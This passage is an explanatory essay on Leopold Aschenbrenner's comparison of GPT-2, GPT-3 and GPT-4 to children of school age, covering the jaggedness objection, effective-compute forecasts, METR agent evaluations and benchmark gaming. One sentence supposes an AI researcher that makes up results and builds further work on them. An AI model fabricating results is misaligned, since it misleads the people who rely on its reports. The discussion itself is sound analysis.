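# Aschenbrenner's "preschooler to smart high-schooler" comparison and the objection from uneven AI abilities

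## What Aschenbrenner claimed

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a book-length essay on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and what will follow. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. By September 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's biography of him, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He mainly uses "AGI" to mean an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

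In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His case starts from three of OpenAI's language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word of a text. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argues that a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 should arrive by the end of 2027 and could bring AI able to do any job a person can do remotely. Critics reply that the models' abilities are too uneven to place on a human growth scale, and that the scale makes AI that can do these jobs look nearer than the evidence shows.

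### The three matches

Aschenbrenner bases the school-age comparison on examples of what each model could do when it was new. For GPT-2 (2019), he points to a half-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes and a paragraph on the Civil War that was the best of ten tries. He says these samples were cherry-picked, and he lists failures beside them. When summarizing articles, GPT-2 barely did better than picking three sentences at random. It could also hardly count to five. When the writer Janelle Shane asked it for its ten favorite animals, it numbered its answers up to 5 and then started again from 3.

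GPT-3 (2020) could learn a simple task from a few examples. It stayed coherent over several paragraphs, corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic, and used a made-up word correctly in a new sentence. It also wrote simple code and marketing copy, which made it the first of the three models with some commercial use.

For GPT-4 (2023), Aschenbrenner could add exam results to the anecdotes. The model wrote and debugged fairly sophisticated code and worked through difficult problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A table in *Brain in a Vat* (2023), taken from OpenAI's figures, puts it at about the 89th percentile in SAT mathematics, the 88th on the law-school admission test and the 90th on the bar exam. GPT-3.5, the model just before it, scored at about the 70th, 40th and 10th percentiles respectively. The scores are approximate. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023),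 OpenAI's staff converted SAT answers into scores with a chart republished on a test-preparation site, and used calculators from a public study site for the Advanced Placement exams. Errors in these conversions might move a result by a few points, but hardly enough to undermine the claim that GPT-4 outscored most of the students who take these tests.

Aschenbrenner also cited MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. The best models solved about 5% of them in 2021, about 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by the time he wrote. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%. For ability above high-school level, he cited GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The best model he cited scored about 60% on it, against about 80% for PhDs in the relevant field. He expected models to master that test within a generation or two.

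Aschenbrenner based the two lower labels on what would have been impressive in a child of that age, so they reflect each model's better performances. None of the labels measures a mental age. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, for instance, even though it had trouble counting to five, which most preschoolers can do.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner projects the next jump by examining what produced the last one. He measures growth in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. He counts this growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a tenfold increase and two are a hundredfold increase. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation adds one OOM of effective compute, as does training with ten times the computation.

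For the computation itself he uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Training took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for GPT-2, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner puts the whole increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or about 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (The lowest estimate for GPT-4 would make it 2,000 times, or 3.3 OOMs.)

Algorithmic progress is harder to observe because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. In image recognition, where most research was public, efficiency improved by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI found a similar but less certain rate for language models. Four years at that rate would give 2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner allows for as little as 1, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, leaving perhaps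 two years of real algorithmic progress.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | about 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

A gain of 5 OOMs is a 100,000-fold increase. The two totals overlap, but the lower half of his forecast, from 3 to 4.5 OOMs, would be a smaller jump than the first. His headline rates of half an OOM a year each from computation and algorithms yield 4 OOMs over four years, or closer to 5 from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2027. "Another jump of the same size" is therefore a fair reading of his best guess, though not of his whole range.

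The last row of the table, "unhobbling", has no number. Aschenbrenner uses the word for changes that let a model use abilities he thinks it already has, such as giving it tools, memory, or room to reason step by step before it answers. He concedes that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as the others, but argues that they are at least roughly as large. One of his examples comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On its set of tasks for agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps), the raw GPT-4 scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later versions with better training and tools scored close to 40%, all without a new underlying model.

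Aschenbrenner adds in parentheses that AI is progressing at "roughly 3x the pace of child development". He doesn't show the calculation, but if a preschooler is about 4 and a smart high-schooler about 17, the models advanced the equivalent of 13 years in 4 calendar years, or 3.25 years per year. Other reasonable ages give similar rates, such as 2.75 for 5 to 16 and 3.75 for 3 to 18. Another four years at the same pace would bring the child to about 30, an age at which people hold doctorates and senior jobs. That fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the next jump will likely produce models able to outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. However, his forecast doesn't depend on the multiplier, which only restates his three comparisons as a rate.

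### From a larger model to a remote worker

The forecast contains two inferences, which rest on different evidence. The first is that if about 5 OOMs of effective compute took models from preschooler to smart high-schooler, about 5 more should take them equally far again. This is supported by considerable research on scaling, in which models improve steadily as effective compute grows. Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's finding that performance on coding problems followed a consistent trend across 6 OOMs. He describes the extrapolation from such trends to general ability as rough and qualitative.

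Aschenbrenner's main chart plots effective compute against the calendar, with school ages alongside. Compute has a unit, since one order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase anywhere on the axis. The school ages turn that axis into a scale of ability, for which he defines no unit. A reader who relies on them will assume that the next 5 OOMs bring as much development as the last 5, but the conversion from compute to ability rests on only three labeled points, all chosen by Aschenbrenner. Scaling research can show that a particular test score rises with compute, but not how many school years a given rise is worth, or whether a year after high school represents the same gain in ability as a year before it.

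The second inference runs from ability to employment. A cleverer chatbot would still be a chatbot, so Aschenbrenner adds unhobbling to get what he calls a drop-in remote worker. This is an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues and uses the company's software. Given a big project, it can go away for the equivalent of weeks and complete the work alone. He names three things that must change to get there:

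- **Onboarding.** GPT-4 resembles a bright new employee five minutes into the job, who has read none of the company's documents. A model that could take in very large amounts of text might absorb that background.
- **Time to think.** By his estimate GPT-4 could make coherent use of only some hundreds of tokens (fragments of words) when working through a problem, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Several months of thought would take millions of tokens, about 4 OOMs more.
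- **Using a computer.** The model would join video calls, send email and operate ordinary applications as a person does.

Aschenbrenner says the remote worker needs an underlying model somewhat better than GPT-4, and "possibly not even that much better". Unhobbling would have to provide most of the improvement. So either of the two inferences could fail without the other. Effective compute could grow on schedule and yield only an expert chatbot, or unhobbling could produce a useful agent from a model that had improved much less.

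Aschenbrenner defines AGI as AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but elsewhere he goes further, writing that the systems of 2027 will be able to automate basically all cognitive jobs, meaning all jobs that could be done remotely. He connects the two claims by supposing that automated AI researchers would quickly solve any remaining obstacles to automating everything else. He allows that robotics may take longer, and that regulation or social choice could slow adoption in medicine and law.

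### His hedges

Aschenbrenner qualifies most of these steps. He calls the comparison of AI with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" before making it, and says again when discussing GPT-3 that it is imperfect, but he uses it because he finds it informative. He writes that GPT-4 is "still somewhat uneven", much better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others, and he attributes most of the gaps to hobbling.

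He also says that the forecast has large error bars. The risk he discusses at greatest length is a shortage of training text. Meta's Llama 3 had already been trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and a large public collection of web pages contains only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. He thought the companies would probably find a way around this, but saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall. He adds that unhobbling might fall short or the long trends might break, but that an algorithmic breakthrough could also bring AGI earlier. In an addendum, he writes that if the current build-up of computing power does not produce AGI within five to ten years, it might be a long way off, because spending cannot keep growing at this rate.

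These passages make the chapter more careful than its slogans. But Aschenbrenner also writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and although he admits that GPT-4's abilities are uneven, he doesn't change its "smart high-schooler" label or his projection.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

This unevenness is now usually called jaggedness. A jagged system performs far above people on some tasks and below them on others that people find no harder. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which described a field experiment and appeared nine months before Aschenbrenner's essay. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, recalled in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that the team invented the term to describe an ability that poorly matched human intuitions of difficulty. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives the same origin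 and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with helping to popularize the word.

The experiment tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group using GPT-4, the model Aschenbrenner later called a smart high-schooler. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. About half the consultants were given 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, including brainstorming, market analysis, and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The working paper reported a quality gain of more than 40%, while the journal version (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an average gain of 32%.

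The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong. The researchers had designed and pretested this case so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the result shows that such tasks exist within ordinary consulting, but not how common they are. It also measures the performance of people working with AI, not of the model alone.

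A more formal definition came later from Google DeepMind. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap extreme values, for example at 3 in either direction. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the resulting scores across tasks:

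J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the capped score on task i, z̄ is the average of those scores and N is the number of tasks. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 on a mathematics test and −1.02 on a visual reasoning test, so its average is 0.49 and its index is 1.50. A model equally far above or below people on every task would have an index of zero. The index therefore measures something the average doesn't, and a school-age label can express only something like the average. Most critics of the comparison in 2024 objected to this limitation without using the word "jagged".

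## The critics' case: a human growth scale hides what the models cannot do

Critics of the school-age comparison made several objections. Some show only that "smart high-schooler" describes GPT-4 badly, while others give reasons to doubt Aschenbrenner's forecast that another jump of the same size would produce a remote worker.

### One axis for people and models

The day after the essay came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) replied in *AGI by 2027?*. He wrote that GPT-4 could do some things better than a smart high-schooler and some worse, but "very few reliably". He also objected to the chart, which has effective compute on one axis and school ages on the other. He called the relation between the two arbitrary and said the double axis "presupposes its own conclusion". A reader who accepts that compute raised the models from preschooler to high-schooler level has nearly accepted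 that more compute will raise them to researcher level.

Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that putting people and models on the same scale hides differences that limit the models even as they grow. In his example, a typical high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but you could almost certainly trust one not to invent court cases for a legal brief. In June 2024, the writer Sarah Constantin had accepted that the models were improving fast but argued that mental age misdescribed the improvement. In her view, GPT-2 sounded like an adult, though an illogical one, and GPT-4 could answer questions better than high-schoolers but didn't start anything on its own.

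We can infer a lot about people's abilities from their school grade because human abilities develop in a fairly regular order. A student who can do calculus can almost always count. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions also tend to do well on others, although researchers dispute why, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* GPT-2 broke the usual order by writing stories when it could hardly count. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that a machine with a given exam score can't necessarily do what a person with a similar score could do. A bar exam result at the 90th percentile is good evidence that a law graduate can handle legal work, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 can.

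In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy rejected the whole idea of growth. He considers language models "inappropriate to think about through an animal lens" because they differ from brains in their structure, in their training data, and especially in what the training rewards. He described a model as a genius polymath and a confused grade-schooler at the same time. He added that human intelligence is jagged too, in its own way. If so, the human standard is also uneven, but employers and examiners know its pattern well and have built jobs and tests around it.

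OpenAI's executives also used school scales, but they gave the same models different grades. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, graded its models at Dartmouth College four days after Aschenbrenner's essay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, graded them differently when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

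| | Aschenbrenner | Murati | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | preschooler | – | – |
| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | toddler | high-school student |
| GPT-4 | smart high-schooler | smart high-schooler | college student |
| Later models | beyond PhDs by the end of 2027 | PhD level for specific tasks in about 18 months | GPT-5: PhD-level expert in any topic |

Murati put GPT-3 below the level Aschenbrenner gave GPT-2, while Altman put it roughly where the other two put GPT-4. If a toddler is 2, an elementary schooler 8, a high-school student 16, a smart high-schooler 17 and a college student 20, the models developed by 15 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Murati's comparison, 9 on Aschenbrenner's and 4 on Altman's. The two models were about three years apart, so these gains equal roughly 5, 3 and 1.3 years of development per calendar year. These figures are not measurements, since Murati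 and Altman were speaking loosely and Altman was describing how the models felt to talk to. But none of the three defined a test for any level, so there is no way to settle who is right.

The objection weakens Aschenbrenner's school-age labels more than his forecast. He could remove the labels and keep his projection of effective compute, but he would lose his basis for saying how much effective compute a model needs to do an AI researcher's work.

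Marcus made one objection that does not depend on the human growth scale. He wrote that GPT-4 already existed in August 2022, and that he knew of no measure on which any model available in mid-2024 surpassed it by as much as it had surpassed the best models of 2020. This objection concerns the pace of progress, so it counts directly against a forecast that assumes the pace will continue.

### A different grade on every test

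A critic can accept comparisons between AI models and humans and still question which ability to compare. In a review of Aschenbrenner on the Bayesian Investor blog on 27 June 2024, the reviewer thought the high-school label was somewhat reasonable by some measures, but perhaps five orders of magnitude too generous for long-term planning.

The reviewer gives no unit for those five orders of magnitude. If the reviewer meant effective compute, the correction would cancel roughly the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, leaving GPT-4 with about the planning ability of a preschooler. If the reviewer meant the length of a plan, and a student can plan a year ahead (about 32 million seconds), dividing by 100,000 leaves a little over five minutes. That is close to Aschenbrenner's own estimate that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few minutes' worth of thought. He treated that limit as something to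 fix by unhobbling, whereas the reviewer counted it against GPT-4's grade.

Yet the reviewer's confidence in the forecast hardly fell. The reviewer at first took the models' weak planning as a sign that automated AI researchers would arrive somewhat later than Aschenbrenner expected, but then decided that the argument depended less on planning than it had seemed to, and was unwilling to bet much against it. The reviewer also thought that AI was developing at closer to a child's pace than to three times that pace, but that Aschenbrenner might have overestimated the distance from a smart high-schooler to an assistant AI researcher. The first correction would delay the forecast and the second would bring it forward, so Aschenbrenner's date might still be right.

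The reviewer argues in part that AI can greatly speed up research without performing every task involved. That is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Aschenbrenner's. Models that plan badly could still speed up a laboratory's work if people did the planning, but they could not replace a remote worker who has to manage a big project alone.

Other tests from the same period would place the models at different grade levels. Kannegieter cites ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to involve no language. By July 2024, the best model had scored 43% on it, against a human average of 84%. He also reports that GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic was never above 10% for numbers with five or more digits. Yet the same model outscored most people who take the bar exam. Kannegieter picked tests that models fail, and Aschenbrenner mostly picked tests that they pass, so neither selection can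 establish an overall grade level.

The "PhD" grade has the same problem. An opinion writer in Dartmouth College's student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), complained that Murati's phrase apparently meant a higher score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions. The description fits GPQA, the science test that Aschenbrenner cited. Murati had limited her claim to specific tasks, but Altman dropped that limit a year later. Some of the evidence that OpenAI offered for GPT-5 didn't involve people with doctorates. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had found GPT-5 better than its other models at tasks from more than 40 occupations. Such a comparison can show progress between models, but it can't place them on a human scale.

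In September 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense. According to Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, he said that the models had some PhD-level capabilities but were not generally capable at that level, and that they could still make simple mistakes in high-school mathematics and counting when a question was put in a certain way. Hassabis leads a competitor of OpenAI, though his remarks also applied to his own company's models. He also set a very high bar for general intelligence, which Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying should mean performing "across the board at the PhD level". No human being does that. His point about high-school mathematics is harder to dismiss, because an employer would worry about a chemist who sometimes miscounted, even though a chemist doesn't need to know law.

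Karpathy's review explains why test scores may overstate the models' abilities. By 2025, developers were training models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check automatically, such as mathematics and coding puzzles. This makes the models much better at those problems and similar ones. Most benchmarks consist of such problems, so a company can train a model on close imitations of the test, and Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks as a result. GPT-4 came out before this training became dominant, so his argument does little to discredit its 2023 exam results. It does weaken later scores as evidence that Aschenbrenner's forecast was on schedule, unless the same gains appear in work that nobody can grade automatically.

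### Learning, which the scale leaves out

Each of Aschenbrenner's labels describes what a model could do when it was new, but a preschooler is promising mostly because of what she will learn to do later. In the same few months, she learns to get along with other children, use unfamiliar tools and draw, and she chooses some of what she learns. Some of the essay's early critics argued that GPT-2 had nothing like this ability to learn. They said it couldn't look for material to study or arrange its own training, and that even GPT-4 couldn't identify the gaps in its knowledge well enough to plan its own learning. Yet Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers at the top of the scale to learn from one another's work and quickly build up the equivalent of millennia of experience. His labels don't show how models would gain that ability.

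In August 2025, Steve Newman compared how much practice teenagers and self-driving cars need, in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours. Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours, more than 10,000 times as many, and were still working up to highways and snow. Newman calls the missing ability sample-efficient learning, which means learning from only a few examples or a little practice.

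The ratio somewhat understates how much experience the teenager needed, because it leaves out what she learned before her first lesson. Sixteen years at 15 waking hours a day come to nearly 90,000 hours of watching objects move and steering her own body around them. If we count those, a million hours of driving is only about 11 times as much experience. Waymo's cars also have to meet a safety standard that few new drivers reach, and they don't run on a language model like GPT-4. So the comparison is better as an illustration of how slowly language models learn than as a measurement.

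For office work, the more relevant gap is continuous learning, Newman's term for how people pick up new skills and knowledge while they work. A model like GPT-5 stays fixed after training. "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job," he writes. Aschenbrenner had said much the same about GPT-4, and his remedy was to have the model read the company's documents. Newman doubts that this will work for large projects, because expanding how much a model can read at once is expensive, and because models can't set memories aside and bring them back as people do. He also observes that finishing one part of a software project helps him understand the rest slightly better. If a separate AI agent does that part and then discards its memory, later work can't draw on what it learned.

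Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that this was the main obstacle to getting humanlike work out of models. He accepted that a model might start out better than an average person at many tasks, but said a user can't give it high-level feedback and expect it to improve as an employee would. Patel wrote that people are so useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice, and less because of raw intelligence. He compared this to a child learning the saxophone, who blows into it, listens to the sound and adjusts.

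Karpathy reached a similar judgment in an October 2025 interview, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. He said AI agents fell short of an employee or an intern, partly because you can't expect them to remember what you tell them. He thought it would take about a decade to work through their problems. Willison agreed that agents able to learn like a human replacement weren't coming in 2025, but pointed out that very good coding agents had already arrived.

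Unlike the dispute over grades, this objection challenges the forecast itself. If neither more compute nor longer reading gives models a workable substitute for learning on the job, they could reach PhD level on every test and still not become drop-in remote workers. The critics haven't shown that a substitute is impossible, and Newman himself leaves open whether the models' enormous breadth of knowledge could make up for slow learning. The answer probably varies by job. A worker who handles standard insurance claims from a written manual has less to learn in the first month than one who takes over a half-finished engineering project.

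### The weakest skill in a job

Kannegieter and Marcus both suggested checking the high-school label against the jobs that high-schoolers do. Kannegieter reasoned that if models were already that smart, they would be doing many more of those jobs on their own. He wrote that they couldn't drive, do accurate arithmetic with long numbers, or handle customer service for a car dealership without a viral disaster. Marcus said he would not hire GPT-4 as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant or grocery store, even if it had a robot body.

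The lifeguard and driver examples count against the "smart high-schooler" label but not against Aschenbrenner's forecast, which covers only remote work. Long arithmetic is a weak example against either, since an employer would give a high-schooler a calculator and could give a model one too. Customer service is the strongest example because people do it remotely and teenagers can learn it. A dealership's chatbot may answer most questions well, but the dealership can't leave it unsupervised if it occasionally promises customers something absurd.

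A system can have a good average across skills and still usually fail at a job that needs all of them. Suppose a worker must get ten different skills right to complete a job. A system that succeeds at each skill 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes the job about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A second system that always succeeds at eight of the skills and always fails at the other two has the same 80% average but never completes the job.

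| Success at each skill | Average | Completes the job alone | Completes it if a person does the two weakest skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at all ten | 80% | 11% | 17% |
| 90% at eight, 40% at two | 80% | 7% | 43% |
| 100% at eight, 0% at two | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The pattern in the third column holds generally. When ten probabilities have a fixed average, their product is largest when they are equal, so any unevenness lowers the chance of completing the whole job. A school-age label works like an average, so it makes an uneven system look closer to being able to do a job than it is.

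Real work is more forgiving than this in some ways. Many jobs don't need every skill every day, and a worker who notices a mistake can try again. Failures may also coincide. If the first system's failures all fell on the same attempts, it would complete 80% of the jobs. None of this helps the third system, which fails at two necessary skills however often it tries. Kannegieter expects trouble even from small error rates. He notes that nobody would get into a self-driving car that was only 90% accurate, and that an AI researcher that occasionally made up a result, then built further work on it, would soon have a body of research full of fabrications.

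The same arithmetic can also support Aschenbrenner's forecast. If the even system improves from 80% to 93% at each skill, its chance of completing the job rises from 11% to 48%, and at 99% it reaches 90%. The third system would also reach 90% if its two missing skills went from 0% to 95%. Automation could therefore come quite suddenly, after years in which the models seemed unable to do the job. But the forecast requires evidence that progress will reach the weakest skills by 2027. A rising average isn't enough, because further gains at the eight strong skills would bring the third system no closer to completing the job.

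The last column of the table shows how an AI system can be very useful without being close to replacing anyone. If a person takes over the two weakest skills and performs them perfectly, the most uneven system completes every job, while the even one completes 17% of them. An employer might reasonably prefer the uneven system as an assistant but would still need the person.

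## Why defenders think the forecast survives

An AI system that still needs a person to do what it does badly is not a drop-in remote worker. Defenders of Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore have to explain why AI's weakest skills will improve enough by the end of 2027, or why the forecast could be correct even if they don't.

### Gaps as hobbles

Aschenbrenner himself considers the weaknesses mostly superficial. He writes that in GPT-4 "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there", but that letting the model apply it will take extra work. His simplest example is mathematics. A person who had to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, and until about 2022 most people used language models that way. When users asked them to work step by step, the same models solved much harder problems. Aschenbrenner estimates that this improved results on such problems as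 much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute would.

He expects similar fixes to supply the three things a remote worker needs: onboarding, time to think and the use of a computer. For onboarding, he cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had been trained on almost no Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Given a grammar and a dictionary, it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person with the same materials.

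Aschenbrenner suspects that a little extra training in planning and catching errors might be enough to let models reason for longer. In the board game Hex, researchers found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training. If language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs more thinking, enough for several months of work, would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, which he compares very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

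Aschenbrenner thought using a computer would be the most straightforward of the three, but he had only early evidence. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, while Devin, an early coding agent, solved 14–23%. He admitted he didn't know how well Devin worked in practice.

Models had become visibly better at long reasoning by early 2025. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, pointed out that OpenAI's o1 model could write up to 100,000 tokens, or about two working days of thought at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute. That figure is a maximum length, so it doesn't show whether o1 used the time as well as a person would.

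### What METR's agents gained

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that such fixes help agents is GPT-4's rise from 5% to nearly 40% on METR's tasks. METR (2024) used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a broken one, and answering questions using a browser. OpenAI's further training had raised the score to 30% by June 2023. METR then added better tools and had a second copy of the model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step, which brought the score to 38%.

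OpenAI's further training produced about as large a gain as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that unhobbling can matter as much as scale.

However, about 25 of the 33 points came from OpenAI's training. METR's tools added only 8 despite considerable effort, and that gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make an agent dramatically better once its developer has trained it competently, although it expected that much room for improvement remained. The 5% may also be too low, because METR's staff had spent only a day or two getting the raw model to act as an agent. Question answering and reasoning also made up about 60% of the test by weight. The result shows that hobbles exist, but not that removing them yields a worker who can manage a project for weeks.

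It also leaves open whether the training released an ability or created one. The Bayesian Investor reviewer, who had doubted GPT-4's planning, was undecided. A chatbot that does better work when a user offers it a tip evidently had some ability it wasn't using, but the reviewer couldn't say how much of the progress came from releasing unused abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, was also torn. He found it useful to ask what a system could do with the right help, especially when judging its risks, but he thought it unfair to say that an AI or a person already had every ability they could show with enough help.

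### The "soft retreat"

In *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*, a critic called the appeal to hobbling a "soft retreat". Aschenbrenner first says that GPT-4 is at the level of a smart high-schooler. When someone points to a task it fails, he can reply that it is hobbled. But the label then describes a hypothetical model without the hobbles, so no failure of the real GPT-4 can count against it. The critic accepted that tools and step-by-step reasoning improve models, but doubted that the gains would keep multiplying.

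The objection from uneven abilities is a fair criticism of the "smart high-schooler" label, but it is less damaging to the forecast, because Aschenbrenner named three gaps in June 2024 and said roughly how he expected developers to close them. He didn't say which result would show that a gap was more than a fixable limitation.

METR (2024) suggests drawing that line between "spurious" and "real" failures in its guidelines for estimating what a model could do after modest improvements. A failure is spurious if a small amount of training or a bug fix removes it, and if the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. For example, an agent might submit its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of its budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix. Evaluators correct the spurious failures, count the real ones against the model, and state that they know of no easy way to do much better.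 Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR described these rules as informed guesses and had not confirmed that the two kinds of failure behave differently.

Under these rules, some of Aschenbrenner's hobbles would probably count as real failures. METR's examples include a model that struggles to use information it read earlier, and a long task whose essential details are hard to compress into what the model can read at once. These resemble the onboarding and long-reasoning gaps that Aschenbrenner expected fairly simple fixes to close.

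A testable version of the defence would list the gaps, name a fix for each, and set the score each fix must reach and the date by which it must do so. It would also need to cap new training, because enough training could supply almost any missing ability, which could then pass for a hobble. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Eli and Joel, uses a suitable unit from an earlier report, expressing each improvement as the multiple of training computation that would have achieved the same gain. They warned that their draft contained a lot of guesswork.

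A survey by Epoch AI, which Aschenbrenner cites, used this measure and found that common techniques typically improved results on many benchmarks by as much as using 5 to 30 times the computation would, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. He claims that the gains from unhobbling roughly match the growth in computation, which was 3.5 to 4 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Developers would need about three to six such techniques, with gains that multiply, to match that growth. That's possible, but techniques often overlap. For example, a model that already checks its own work gains less from having a second model check it.

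The amount of hidden ability may also have shrunk. In a 2025 debate over *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant guessed that it had stayed level or fallen since GPT-4. By then, developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to bring out most of the ability that was easy to reach. The same participant thought models might still have unused ability on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. One could estimate how much by supposing that better prompting and tools would make a model as good at messy work as it already is at the tasks it trained on. Defenders can still use hobbling to explain some of a model's weaknesses, but only up to that limit.

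### The forecast without the school ages

Another way to defend Aschenbrenner's forecast is to make the case without the comparison to children. The argument is then that effective compute will grow by about five orders of magnitude, and that models will keep improving steadily with compute, as they have so far. Tamay Besiroglu, who had researched these trends, called the case well-articulated in June 2024 and said that his own probability for drop-in remote workers by 2027 was not far from Aschenbrenner's. Nathan Delisle checked the essay's numbers a year after it appeared and found that they mostly held up. *Retrospective Book Review* suggests that enormous spending on compute may be squeezing decades of progress into years.

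Defenders do need something else to connect compute with the work an AI can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, accepted that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but only because people were too ignorant to rule it out. He thought nobody knew how far up Aschenbrenner's chart human-level research lay. Extending a straight line can predict when compute will reach a given amount, but not whether that amount is enough for human-level research.

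Benchmark scores alone can't support the forecast. Aschenbrenner expected the models of 2027 to master every benchmark that existed in 2024, but added in a footnote that this was "not saying much", because it mostly reflects how hard it is to write a difficult enough test.

Mowshowitz estimated the odds of this problem in a longer response that June. He saw an 85% chance that the underlying trends would continue for a while and, if they did, about a 50% chance that they would produce roughly the abilities Aschenbrenner expected. He stressed that he was very unsure of the 50%, and that every answer he considered sounded crazy. Multiplying the two estimates gives about 43%, without a strict 2027 deadline. A prediction market he had set up gave a 33% chance of a drop-in worker by the end of 2027.

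Aschenbrenner had read a draft of that response, and he and Mowshowitz agreed that the comparison with human development was flawed. Mowshowitz thought it more flawed than Aschenbrenner did, but saw a decent chance that it would lead to about the right answer. If 5 more OOMs do produce a remote worker, the forecast will have been right even if GPT-4 never resembled a high-schooler.

METR later offered a better way to relate models' abilities to work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measure task length by how long people take, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. Aschenbrenner's remote worker would need a horizon of several weeks, at a success rate well above half, so progress toward it can be measured in hours of human work instead of school years.

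The measure is still easy to distort. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths relevant to leading models at the time. One more success would therefore raise the score in that range by 7 percentage points, and a company could improve its result by training on similar tasks. A long time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that the real-world meaning of benchmark results is unclear.

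### Automating only AI research

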